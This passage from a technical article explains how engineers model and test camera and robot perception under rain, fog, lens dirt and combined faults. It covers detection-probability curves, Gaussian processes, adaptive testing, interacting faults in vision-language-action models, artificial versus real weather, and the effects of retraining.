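With 1 miss in 1,000 and 1% of detections late, failures total about 1.1%. To bring the total down to 1%, the team would have to lower the rain limit from 6.6 to 6.4 mm/h, before allowing for uncertainty in the coefficients.

Functions that run continuously, such as lane keeping, have no separate encounters to count. For these, Werling and colleagues add one to the number of failures and divide by the hours of testing. In their example, 2,000 hours without a failure give an estimated rate of 1 failure in 2,000 hours.

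### Fitting pass/fail results

Inspectors who look for cracks in aircraft parts often know only whether they found each crack. They fit a probability-of-detection curve, which usually has the logistic form

P(detection) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bx*))

where *x* is the size of the crack or its logarithm. The curve rises from near 0 for tiny cracks to near 1 for large ones. Inspectors often quote the size at which they can claim 90% detection with 95% confidence.

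The standard reference is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook that gives guidance but sets no requirements. According to Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*, which describes the accompanying software, the method produces detection curves with 95% confidence bounds and shows how detection trades off against noise. It accepts either hit-or-miss results or the strength of the inspection signal. A separate standard, *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023), covers hit-or-miss results.

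For a camera, *x* could be the rain rate, and a "hit" could mean that it detected the stationary car from at least 30.1 m away. This approach suits tests that record only a pass or a fail, such as whether a production car braked. It is also useful when complete misses are common, because a miss counts as a fail and needs no separate model.

If the distances are available, though, converting them to passes and fails discards much of their information. With 20 approaches at each of the five rain rates, the invented model would give about 20, 20, 19, 12 and 3 hits as the rain gets heavier. A logistic curve fitted to those counts has *a* = 7.61 and *b* = −0.474, which puts the 50% point at 16.1 mm/h and the 99% point at 6.4 mm/h, both close to the regression estimates. But the 95% confidence limit for 99% detection is about 1 mm/h (using a large-sample approximation), compared with 5.1 mm/h from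 the distances. Nearly all the approaches in light rain are hits, so the counts contain little information about how close the camera came to failing.

### Curved surfaces

If a plot shows that distance holds steady and then drops, a straight line is the wrong model. The spline in *Perception Characteristics Distance* fits one curved relationship by combining 10 smooth pieces, with a penalty for sharp bends so that the curve doesn't follow the noise. It works well for a single factor with plenty of data. When several factors have curved effects and interact, engineers often use a Gaussian process instead.

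A Gaussian process rests on the assumption that similar conditions give similar results. Engineers choose a formula for how the similarity fades, such as

correlation = e^−(*r* − *r*′)²/2ℓ²

where *r* and *r*′ are two rain rates and ℓ is a length scale. If ℓ is 5 mm/h, the results at 10 and 12 mm/h have a correlation of 0.92, while those at 10 and 20 mm/h have a correlation of only 0.14. In a simulator without random noise, one run at 10 mm/h would cut the standard deviation of the prediction at 12 mm/h by 62%, but by only 1% at 20 mm/h.

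With many runs, the prediction at a new condition has

mean = *m* + **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹(**y** − *m*)

variance = *s*² − **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**k**

Here **y** contains the measured log-distances, *m* is the average expected before testing, and *s*² is the variance around it. **K** contains the covariances between the tested conditions, **k** contains the covariances between the new condition and each tested one, and **I** is the identity matrix. The predicted mean weights nearby tests more heavily, and the predicted variance grows where there are few tests. Engineers can therefore see which parts of the surface they know well, but they have to add the noise term σ² back to the variance before predicting a single encounter.

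Gaussian processes suit simulations with a handful of factors and up to a few thousand runs. Beyond that, the basic calculation becomes slow, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs. They are less suitable for a track test with 25 approaches, which may not provide enough data to estimate ℓ. If the estimate of ℓ is too long, the model's uncertainty estimates will be too small between the tested conditions. A straight line has fewer parameters to estimate and is easier to check.

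### Placing new tests near the floor

A team that only wants to know where performance crosses the floor can do most of its runs near that point. If the simulator has no noise and distances always shorten as rain increases, the team can keep halving the interval that contains the crossing. Eight halvings narrow a range of 20 mm/h to less than 0.1 mm/h, whereas an even grid with 0.1 mm/h spacing would need about 200 runs.

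With noise or several factors, the team can use a Gaussian process to choose each run:

1. Run a small space-filling design and fit the model.
2. At many untested conditions, calculate the gap between the predicted value and the floor, and divide it by the standard deviation of the prediction.
3. Run the condition with the smallest result, because that is where the model is least sure which side of the floor the camera is on.
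4. Refit the model and repeat until every condition is clearly on one side or the budget runs out.

Suppose the model predicts a log-distance of 3.50 at 14 mm/h, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 3.30 at 18 mm/h, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Both are about 0.1 from the floor of 3.405. The first is 1.9 standard deviations away and the second only 0.9, so the next run should be at 18 mm/h. Choosing runs this way finds the boundary for the median. For a 99% limit, the team should subtract 2.33σ from each prediction first.

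Adaptive search works best in simulation, where the rain is easy to change. On a track, waiting for the right rain before every run could take more time than the search saves. The search can also fail to find a second region of failures if the first few runs weren't near it, so the team should keep some runs for conditions the model predicts are safe. Because the search concentrates on difficult conditions, its runs aren't a representative sample, and counting misses in them would give the wrong miss rate for the road.

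### Accept, restrict, improve or test more

The team compares the floor with both the best estimate and the tolerance bound throughout the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the car is meant to drive itself.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The bound meets the floor everywhere, and misses are within their allowance | Accept |
| Both conditions hold in only part of the domain, and the car can stay within that part | Restrict the operating domain |
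| The best estimate falls short in conditions the car has to handle | Improve the system |
| The best estimate meets the floor but the bound doesn't, or there are too few encounters to estimate misses | Test more |

In the invented example with 100 approaches, the bound gives 5.1 mm/h and the best estimate gives 6.6 mm/h. If the car only has to drive in up to 4 mm/h of rain, the team can accept the camera, provided misses are rare enough. If it has to manage 6 mm/h, more tests could settle the question, but the team would need about 530 approaches in total, even if the estimates didn't change. If it has to manage 10 mm/h, more tests would probably confirm that the camera isn't good enough.

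Restricting the domain can mean a lower speed instead of a ban on rain. The example has so far used the dry-road floor, which is too lenient. With a deceleration of 4 m/s² on a wet road, and the same delay and margin, the limits from the 100 approaches become:

| Speed | Wet-road floor | Heaviest rain |
|---|---|---|
| 17 m/s | 45.6 m | None |
| 12 m/s | 25.0 m | 8.9 mm/h |
| 8 m/s | 13.0 m | 20 mm/h, the heaviest tested |

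At 17 m/s, only about 97% of detections would meet the wet-road floor even in the lightest rain. At 8 m/s, the equation would give a limit above 20 mm/h, but the team has no data above 20 mm/h and should set the limit there. The table uses the detection distances measured at 17 m/s for lower speeds too. This assumption is probably cautious, since the sensors in the BMW example detected obstacles later at higher speeds.

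If the team decides to improve the camera, it can use the model to choose how. With the original floor of 30.1 m, making every detection distance 10% longer would raise the 99% limit from 6.6 to 8.5 mm/h. Reducing σ from 0.20 to 0.15 would raise it to 8.9 mm/h without changing the median distance. Removing the causes of occasional late detections can therefore raise the limit more than extending the camera's typical range. Werling and colleagues add that some of the estimated risk may come from cautious assumptions, and suggest using sensitivity analysis to find which of these are worth replacing with data.

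An improved detector needs a new fit because the old coefficients describe the old version. The new fit should use the approaches reserved for the final version. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting the developers' access to such data.

Testing more carries a similar risk. A team that adds ten approaches at a time and stops as soon as the bound clears the floor gets many chances to pass by luck, so its real confidence is lower than 95%. It should fix the number of extra approaches before running them, or use a statistical method that accounts for repeated looks at the data.

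## Where the fitted model misleads

The rain limit in the previous section is only as accurate as its equation, which assumes that each extra millimetre of rain reduces detection distance by the same percentage. Several studies from 2026 found trained models that violate other common assumptions, which often hold for brakes and bearings. With more than one factor, engineers often assume that the effects add up and that trends continue a little beyond the tested levels. They may also assume that the degradation that harmed one detector most will also harm the next one most.

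### Faults that hide each other

When two faults are each enough to make a robot fail, repairing only one barely helps. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in OpenVLA and π0.5, two trained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In a simulator, each model attempted ten object-handling tasks under clean conditions, each of six faults alone, all 15 pairs and 2 of the 20 possible triples, for 2,500 attempts in total per model. The faults were changed lighting, a changed camera viewpoint, a different table, an extra object, blur and fog.

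They define a fault's contribution as the drop in failure risk when someone removes it and leaves everything else as it is:

contribution = P(failure with all the faults) − P(failure without this one)

Measuring a fault's effect on risk directly takes two sets of runs from the same starting scene. A separately trained risk model avoids this by representing the scene and each fault with its own group of numbers. Setting a fault's group to zero gives the estimated risk without that fault. The table shows the estimates for OpenVLA with the lighting and viewpoint faults together.

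| Repair | Estimated drop in failure risk |
|---|---|
| Lighting only | 0.04 |
| Viewpoint only | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.86 |

If the effects of the two repairs were additive, repairing both faults would cut the risk by 0.23. The simulated runs showed a drop of 0.85, so the large figure isn't an artifact of the risk model. OpenVLA failed in 85% of attempts with the lighting fault alone and in 96% with the viewpoint fault alone. With both faults present, repairing just the lighting therefore lowers the failure rate only from about 100% to 96%.

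Single-factor tests misattribute such failures. Repairing one fault at a time on the failing robot makes both faults look minor. Adding one fault at a time to clean conditions shows that both are serious, but their effects can't be added together. A drop of 0.85 means that the clean failure rate is at most 15%. Adding 70 percentage points for the lighting fault and 81 for the viewpoint fault would put the failure rate with both as high as 166%.

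A logistic model, like the one for pass/fail results in the previous section, avoids this impossible result. It adds the effects on the scale ln[P/(1 − P)], so P can't exceed 1. A clean failure rate of 15% is −1.73 on this scale, the lighting fault adds 3.47, and the viewpoint fault adds 4.91. The total, 6.65, is a failure rate of 99.9%. The model predicts that the failure rate drops by 0.04 with the lighting repair, 0.15 with the viewpoint repair and 0.85 with both, close to the study's figures. But this is weak evidence for the logistic form, because almost any model with a ceiling of 100% would fit two faults this severe.

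Failures like these also undermine small fractional designs, which rely on three-factor interactions being negligible. Suppose any one of three faults always makes a robot fail, and a fourth factor, the colour of the table, has no effect. In the eight-run half-fraction described earlier, the robot succeeds only in the run with none of the three faults, and the design sets the table colour to its low level in that run. All four factors get the same coefficient, 0.125, so the colour seems as harmful as the real faults. OpenVLA is fairly close to this case, because blur alone also made it fail in 84% of attempts.

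π0.5 was sensitive mainly to blur, and its effects were mostly additive. Since both models faced the same kinds of fault in the same tasks, the interaction must depend on the trained model as well as on the faults. A team that replaces its model therefore has to test the pairs again.

Looking at the images can't replace these tests. The researchers also had three general-purpose vision-language models rate how much each fault contributed. The stronger ones recognised which faults were present with over 90% accuracy. But when several faults affected OpenVLA at once, the three models' ratings were off by 0.24 to 0.31 on average, compared with 0.10 for the risk model.

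The average error of 0.10 makes the estimates of 0.04 and 0.19 rough, but it is far too small to explain the gap between 0.23 and 0.86. The evidence on interactions also comes almost entirely from simulation, and the only combination tested on a real robot arm was blur with fog.

Testing every pair of faults, as this study did, shows which pairs need an interaction term. But six faults, each present or absent, have 64 combinations, and the researchers tested only 24, including the one with no faults. A team can test the remaining combinations or limit its claim to two faults at a time. The narrower claim is useful only if the machine can detect a third fault.

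### Weather, occlusion and distance together

Dai and Berleant (2021) pointed out in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* that earlier benchmarks for image classifiers usually corrupted each picture in only one way. They built 69 sets of test images, most of which combined two changes, such as noise and rotation.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, combines many more conditions in a driving simulator, where a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). The researchers used three levels each of cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles, and four degrees of occlusion, from a fully visible sign to a mostly hidden one, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more obstacles, such as trees and graffiti.

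The researchers ran five detectors on each scenario and averaged the detectors' confidence that the sign was there. A scenario passed if the average reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign and then stayed at or above 0.75. The car needs that distance to stop on a dry road. They chose 0.75 to limit false alarms and because similar work commonly uses values between 0.70 and 0.80, but they note that it isn't a universal safety benchmark.

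Fog and a low sun harmed detection more than the other weather factors did. One detector's results varied most at night in the densest fog. Occlusion delayed detection even in good weather. In the four cases below, a parked ambulance partly hides the sign.

| Weather and light | Distance at which average confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear day | about 13.5 m |
| Heavy rain, night | about 12.5 m |
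| Heavy rain, some cloud, day | 11 to 12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog, night | 11 to 12 m |

With clear weather and nothing in the way, confidence reached the threshold well before 25.55 m. The ambulance therefore reduced the distance at which the sign was detected by more than 12 m, while bad weather reduced it by at most about another 2.5 m. The ambulance probably hid too much of the sign until the car was close, whatever the weather. An engineer who tested weather only with the ambulance present would conclude that weather hardly matters, which is false on an open road.

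The pass mark is too lenient in rain. The researchers used the dry-road distance of 25.55 m throughout, although they calculated 50.72 m for a wet road. A detector that became confident at 30 m in heavy rain would pass, but the car would stop about 20 m past the sign. The researchers also illustrate their findings with selected cases, which can't show how often each combination fails.

The paper describes testing every combination as a fundamental limitation of its design, because the number of scenarios grows too fast to add more factors or finer levels. It suggests random sampling or a search guided by the difficult cases. The fractional and space-filling designs described earlier would also help. All these methods leave some combinations untested, so the team still has to decide which combinations it is willing to predict from the fitted model.

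### Sudden collapse

A straight-line regression predicts that a small change in conditions will cause a small change in performance, but some of the stop-sign results contradict this. In one simulation with clear weather and an altered sign, average confidence fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car drove 3 m closer. In a road test at 10 mph (16 km/h), with a person partly hiding the sign, confidence reached 0.75 at about 28 m and stayed high until about 12 m. At about 10 m it dropped from 0.85 to 0.15. It recovered at about 7 m, just before the car reached its 6 m stopping distance.

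In the road test, the detector first detected the sign at 28 m but reported it without interruption only from 7 m. The distance of uninterrupted detection is a safer response variable than the distance of first detection, but it may still change abruptly.

A detector's detection rate can fall sharply even if its confidence declines steadily. In an invented example, a detector's confidence in a car 40 m away averages 0.80 with a clean lens and falls by 0.01 for each percentage point of the lens covered in dirt. The confidence varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the detector reports the car when its confidence exceeds 0.50. It finds the car in 99% of images with 20% of the lens covered, in half of them with 30% covered, and in fewer than 1% with 40% covered.

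In another invented example, a team tests a camera with 5% and 10% of the lens covered. Both levels are mild, and the median detection distance hardly changes.

| Lens covered | Actual median distance | Line through the tests at 5% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 m | 60 m |
| 10% | 57 m | 57 m |
| 15% | 54 m | 54 m |
| 20% | 31 m | 51 m |
| 25% | 12 m | 48 m |
| 30% | 6 m | 45 m |

The fitted line reaches the floor of 30.1 m at 55% dirt, but the actual distance falls below the floor just after 20%. More runs at 5% and 10%, or a centre point at 7.5%, would not reveal the error, because the response is straight between the two tested levels.

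To find the collapse, the team has to test the dirtiest lens the car is likely to have. If the camera fails at 30%, further tests at 20% and 25% would place the limit between those two levels. The team could then fit a curve with a steep drop, but they couldn't have located the drop from the first two levels alone, whatever equation they used. A Gaussian process's uncertainty would at least have grown beyond 10%, provided its length scale wasn't too long.

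Recording the detector's confidence can give an earlier warning. In the example with the car 40 m away, average confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.70 between 5% and 10% dirt, even though the detector still finds the car in nearly every image. Extending that trend correctly predicts that half the detections will be lost at 30% dirt. But this works only if confidence falls steadily, and in the stop-sign tests it sometimes jumped.

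When several factors vary, performance may collapse in only a small share of their combinations. If the detector fails in 1% of the possible combinations, 100 randomly chosen tests have a 37% chance of missing all of them. Even 299 random tests without a failure, enough for the 99% claim in the previous section, can't rule out failing combinations or show that they are rare on the road.

### Beyond the tested conditions

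Delcore's University of Waterloo thesis, *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation* (2026), examined whether predictions carry over between mild and severe degradation. Delcore ran UniAD and ST-P3, two "end-to-end" models that handle the whole task from sensor data to driving decisions, under 24 conditions, including bad weather, poor light, distorted images and failed sensors. A risk score combined the time to a possible incident, the distance involved and the severity of the impact. A separate predictor, trained on the driving model's intermediate outputs, estimated how far this score would depart from its normal level.

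Predictors trained on severe conditions worked reliably in milder ones, but those trained on mild conditions failed badly in severe ones. The dirty-lens example suggests this is because the model interpolates in the first case and extrapolates in the second. If the team had tested a clean lens, with a median distance of 63 m, and 30% dirt, with 6 m, a line between these points would have reached the floor at 17% dirt. That is slightly stricter than the true limit of just over 20%, whereas the mild tests put the limit at 55%.

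Predictions from severe tests can be too high. If the first traces of dirt caused most of the loss, a straight line between the clean and severe results would overestimate detection distance at the levels in between. The team should therefore test at least one milder level as well as the severe end. Delcore's result comes from only two driving models and concerns overall risk, so it is a reason to include severe tests but doesn't prove that a detection-distance model will carry over to milder conditions.

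A risk model's estimates can change with the severity of the degradation and still be inaccurate. Sobolewski and colleagues applied their model to six fog densities, five of which were missing from its training data. The estimated contribution of fog changed with density, as it should, but the researchers compared the estimates with a single fixed failure rate rather than with new robot runs at each density. That comparison can't show whether the estimates were right.

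A team can also extrapolate without leaving any factor's tested range. Suppose it tests rain up to 20 mm/h with a clean lens, and lens dirt up to 30% in dry weather. It then has no data for heavy rain on a dirty lens, and checking each factor separately would not reveal the gap. The team should define its limit by the combinations it tested, or add a run with both factors at their highest levels.

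Sensor failure needs separate treatment because tests with dirty lenses would be a poor guide to what happens when a camera fails. When a camera failed in Delcore's tests, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 reported objects that weren't there. A response model for detection distance would count UniAD's result as a series of misses, but it might count ST-P3's as successful detections if a false object happened to appear where a real one stood.

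The team should test each driving model with each sensor switched off, and count false objects as well as missed ones. The team may not need a regression if the car can recognise a dead camera and stop safely. Partial failures, such as a camera that freezes for half a second or sends the same image twice, are harder to list completely, and the claim doesn't cover failures that nobody has tested.

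### Which degradation does the most harm

Engineers rank degradations so that they can drop the mild ones from an experiment, or test only the worst and assume the rest are safe. This saves work if the ranking stays the same when the trained model changes. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with publicly available parameters on more than 32,000 multiple-choice questions about videos, using both clean and degraded versions. The drop in the percentage of correct answers can't be converted to a detection distance, but it shows whether different trained models share the same weaknesses.

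Of the 12 degradations, a simulated obstruction on glass in front of the camera reduced accuracy the most for all 23 models, by 20.1 percentage points on average. Defocus reduced accuracy by 14.1 points on average and was second worst for 22 models, while underexposure was second worst for the other.

They agree less about the weather in driving videos. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points for three of the models and the average for all 23.

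| Model | Rain | Snow | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 8.8 | 11.9 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 12.0 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| Average of 23 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 6.4 |

Of these four conditions, snow was the worst for 15 models, rain for five and fog for two, while one model lost equally in rain and snow. Snow is the worst on average, but it was the mildest for Qwen3-VL 4B, so a developer who tested that model only in snow would have missed its larger losses in the other three.

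Each type of weather had different videos and only one strength, so the average order may partly reflect the choice of videos and settings. That choice can't explain why the order differs between models, because all 23 answered questions about the same videos. Chance may explain some of those differences. If a fifth of a model's answers changed between the clean and degraded videos, the difference between its losses in two types of weather would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and many of the gaps are smaller than that. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Qwen3-VL 4B have gaps of 3.1 points in opposite directions, which are harder to attribute to chance, even though these models are among the most extreme examples.

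The ranking also depends on the task. On the easiest questions, which ask about an obvious object or event, snow lowered scores by an average of 13.9 points and fog by 11.4. On the hardest, which require several observations, fog lowered them by 7.2 and snow by 6.7. A ranking based on one measure, such as benchmark accuracy, may therefore be wrong for another, such as detection distance.

The strength of a degradation can matter more than its type. Night was the mildest of the four driving conditions for 20 of the 23 models. In Sobolewski and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, near-darkness raised the failure risk by 0.96, compared with 0.56 for fog and 0.24 for blur. The tasks and models differ, but so does the amount of light, so a ranking of conditions needs physical units, as the factor table does.

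Developers can repeat the screening for each new version of a detector, which takes little effort if they already have recordings to replay. They should keep any factor that ranked high for an earlier version, and state which version, strength and response the ranking applies to. The agreement on obstruction and defocus is a good reason to include both in every camera experiment, however weather ranks on average. But the next detector could have a different weakness, and results from artificial weather may not hold outdoors. When He and colleagues switched to footage of real rain, snow, fog and night, some models that had outperformed others in the artificial versions did worse.

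## Where the tests stop representing real operation

A response model can fit its test results closely and still give the wrong limit for the road if the tests differed from real operation. Developers may have used artificial rain, applied degradations one at a time, or omitted an important condition. They may also have trained the detector on the same degradations they tested it with, or retrained it after the tests. Running more of the same tests won't correct any of these errors.

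### Artificial and real degradation

Much of today's testing with artificial damage follows ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the benchmark, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs, each at five severities. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. A classifier's score on one corruption is the sum of its error rates at the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. Its overall score is the average over all 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet50 scored 76.7.

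The benchmark lets researchers compare classifiers on the same degraded images, but it only roughly imitates weather. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. ImageNet photographs don't include distance data, so the software can't reproduce this effect and would obscure a car at 100 m as much as one at 10 m.

Newer software estimates distances and adds weather accordingly. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) presents a renderer that adds reflections, puddles, fog and falling rain to street photographs. Two of the three older renderers in its comparison leave out puddles and reflections. That may matter, because earlier research cited in the paper found that puddles and cloud cover harmed segmentation (labelling each pixel by what it shows) more than rain streaks alone did. A detector tested only with streaks could therefore seem better in rain than it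 is.

Tijink and colleagues also asked 77 people to rate the images for realism on a five-point scale. About 61% of the ratings for the new renderer were 4 or 5, compared with 60% for TPSeNCE, an older renderer based on a trained image generator. The researchers had already discarded TPSeNCE images with misplaced effects, so its rating is probably too high. A larger problem for setting a floor is that the ratings measure how realistic the images look to people, but a detector may respond to other features of the image.

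Checking artificial images against real ones only partly solves this problem. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, compares its artificial rain and snow with real photographs. Every severity must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images on two measures of appearance for each type of weather. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't establish whether models would rank the same in real weather. The video tests by He and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they would, since the order of some models changed when the tests switched to real footage.

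Recorded weather avoids these problems, but the recordings may differ in more than the weather. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Mean average precision fell by up to 62.9% at night. They attribute the losses to the change in conditions alone, but the clear images came from a different collection than the others. Differences in cameras, streets or labelling could explain part of the drop.

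Real test sets can also be very small. The night images contain only 22 trucks, so if a detector found 11 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 31% to 69%. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a set of real foggy scenes, has 101 images. It adds that researchers usually report average precision rather than performance at the threshold a car would use.

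A team can check its artificial weather against a modest number of real runs. Suppose detection distance falls by about 5% per mm/h in artificial rain, as in the earlier model, but by about 8% per mm/h in real rain. At 10 mm/h, the median distance would be 40 m in artificial rain and 30 m in real rain. With the scatter assumed earlier, 25 real approaches would measure the median to within about 8%, easily enough to detect the difference. Using the real-rain rate would lower the 99% rain limit from 6.6 to 4.1 mm/h.

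Artificial weather is still useful for training. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, trained detectors on artificial fog before fine-tuning them on scarce real images. Detectors trained on a mixture of fog densities matched those trained on a single density while using 25% fewer artificial images. Varied training images may therefore help more than additional ones, but the final test still needs real fog.

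### Causes that bring several degradations together

On a dark road, a camera can brighten its images in three ways. A longer exposure blurs moving objects, a higher ISO setting amplifies the signal and makes noise more visible, and a wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus. A detector may therefore receive images with blur, noise and poor focus at once, and testing each separately may not predict how well it performs on them.

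Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, propose measuring the effects of the causes, such as light and exposure, on images that contain the natural mixture of damage. The audit has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects, such as from light to exposure.
2. For every image, record the value of each factor and whether the model was right.
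3. For the factor under study, use the diagram to find which other factors could distort the comparison.
4. Fit a model that predicts correctness from all of these factors.
5. For every image, predict correctness at two values of the chosen factor, and average the differences.

In symbols, the effect of changing factor *V* from *v* to *v*′ on the score *M* is

effect = E[*M* | do(*V* = *v*′)] − E[*M* | do(*V* = *v*)]

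where E is an average and "do" means that someone sets the factor, as in an experiment, instead of just observing it. The effect includes any changes that *V* causes in other factors.

An invented example shows why step 3 matters. The table gives the share of stationary cars that a camera detects in time.

| Light | Short exposure | Long exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Dusk | 95% | 90% |
| Night | 80% | 70% |

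Suppose the team has the same number of recordings at each exposure, but 80% of the short exposures come from dusk and 80% of the long ones from night. The overall rates are 92% for short exposures and 74% for long ones, a gap of 18 percentage points. In the same light, long exposure lowers the rate by only 5 or 10 points, or 7.5 on average, and the rest of the gap comes from darkness.

Drenkow and colleagues simulated ten sets of conditions, each with five related corruptions, and created 50,000 ImageNet images for each. The table shows how much accuracy ResNet50 lost, in percentage points, when two of the corruptions went from absent to mild. The second column comes from one of the ten sets.

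| Corruption | On its own | Alongside four others |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise (random wrong pixels) | 29.1 | 12.4 |
| Changed contrast | 14.1 | 27.2 |

Tests of single corruptions would have led the developers to fix the noise first, even though contrast did more harm when the corruptions were combined. Noise may have done less harm in combination because the other corruptions had already caused many of the same errors.

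The audit's estimates differed from the true effects by less than one point on average. When the researchers removed up to four arrows from the diagram, the average error grew by less than half a point. However, all the evidence comes from simulation, and the main tests used image corruptions as stand-ins for camera settings. Further tests used rendered scenes with varying light, exposure and aperture, but not ISO. The researchers say they had no choice, because public image collections rarely include enough information on camera settings.

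A car developer can record those settings in its own data. But automatic exposure may always choose the same value in the same light, and then no calculation can separate the effect of the exposure from the effect of the light. The team would have to override the automatic setting in some of its track runs.

### Training on the test

Developers often train a detector on artificially damaged images, which usually improves its score on that kind of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on ImageNet-C's corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles damage it wasn't trained on.

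Even without such training, the score can mislead if several corruptions test nearly the same weakness. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this by training one copy of a classifier on corruption A, another on corruption B, and a third on clean images. They then calculated

overlap = ½ × (gain on B from training on A / gain on B from training on B + gain on A from training on B / gain on A from training on A)

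where a gain is the improvement over the classifier trained on clean images. They count negative results as zero. Suppose training on lens clouding gives 60% of the improvement on dirty images that training on dirt itself would give, and training on dirt gives 40% of the possible improvement on clouding. The overlap is 0.5.

ImageNet-C's three kinds of noise overlapped strongly, so a classifier made resistant to one of them scores better on all three. Blur, noise, pixelation and compression also overlapped, probably because they all damage fine texture. Laugros and colleagues then compared an ordinary ResNet50 with four versions that other researchers had trained to be more robust. The table uses the same type of score as ImageNet-C, so lower is better. "Obstruction", which isn't in the benchmark, is a plain square that hides part of the image.

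| Version | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other seven corruptions | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 69 |
| Augmix | 66 | 65 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 72 |

All four improved more on the first group than on the second. ANT improved by 21 points on the first and 5 on the second. Weighting the groups equally would only lower its average gain from 13.5 to 13 points, so developers should report the groups separately rather than rely on reweighting alone.

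Three of the four performed worse than the ordinary version when something blocked part of the image. That is a serious weakness in a car with mud on its lens, and it could not have shown up in the ImageNet-C score.

Training on one kind of image corruption can improve performance on others. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) added noise to half of each batch of training images and found improvements on corruptions other than noise, as reported in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They suggest that an earlier study found no such benefit because it used much stronger noise. Their "non-noise" group includes blur, which overlaps with noise, and this may explain part of the improvement. Their ANT method also gained 5 points on the other seven corruptions, which suggests that some of the improvement is more general.

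A team should reserve some types of degradation for testing. For example, if it trains on digitally simulated dirt, it should test with real mud. Degradations that lower scores in the same way can all stay in the test, even if the team counts them as one in the average. *CrowdCC* keeps them because they can still arise in different parts of the camera and need different repairs.

### Conditions missing from the list

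The factor table for the partly blocked lane includes rain but not a wet road. On the test track, the rain towers wet the road, so it is wet in every rainy run and no others. A real road stays wet after the rain stops. The rain rate is then zero, so the model predicts the dry-weather median of 67 m, even though lights reflect off the road.

If those reflections shortened every detection distance by 20%, only 78% of detections at 17 m/s would meet the wet-road floor of 45.6 m, instead of the 97% the model predicts. Repeating the same runs wouldn't reveal the error, because none of them combines a wet road with dry air.

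What an experiment says about a factor nobody chose to vary depends on what the factor did during the tests.

| Behaviour during the tests | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It stayed the same | The limit applies only at that value |
| It varied at random | It adds to the scatter, and the limit applies to the mixture in the tests |
| It changed along with a tested factor | The model attributes its effect to the tested factor |

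A causal audit can't necessarily correct for an unrecorded factor afterwards. Drenkow and colleagues point out that such a factor can make an effect impossible to estimate from the data. Their test of incorrect causal diagrams doesn't address this case, because they added and removed arrows but not factors.

If the team has identified a condition but not tested it, the condition's frequency limits how much it can add to the overall failure rate. If a wet road without rain accounts for 0.5% of encounters, it can add at most 0.5 percentage points, even if the camera fails every time. If it accounts for 5%, it could by itself make a 99% success claim false. Either way, the team can't claim that the camera meets a floor in that condition.

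A random sample of real encounters is the best evidence about conditions nobody has thought of. If the camera passes all 299 encounters required for the earlier 99% claim, the claim also covers conditions missing from the list, in proportion to how often they occur, as long as the mix of conditions stays the same. At BMW's illustrative rate of one encounter every 50 hours, collecting the sample would take about 15,000 hours of driving. The team should also inspect the encounters that differ most from the model's predictions, because they may share a cause that the team can add to the next experiment.

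### After retraining

Retraining can change a detector's response to every condition, even conditions absent from the new training images. Suppose the earlier camera model, ln *d* = 4.2 − 0.05*r*, becomes ln *d* = 4.3 − 0.08*r* after retraining, with the same scatter. The dry-weather median rises from 67 to 74 m. But in rain above 3.3 mm/h, the new version detects the car later than the old one, and the 99% limit falls from 6.6 to 5.4 mm/h. If most encounters are in dry weather, the average detection distance still rises, so a team that looked only at the average would approve the update and keep a rain limit that is now too high.

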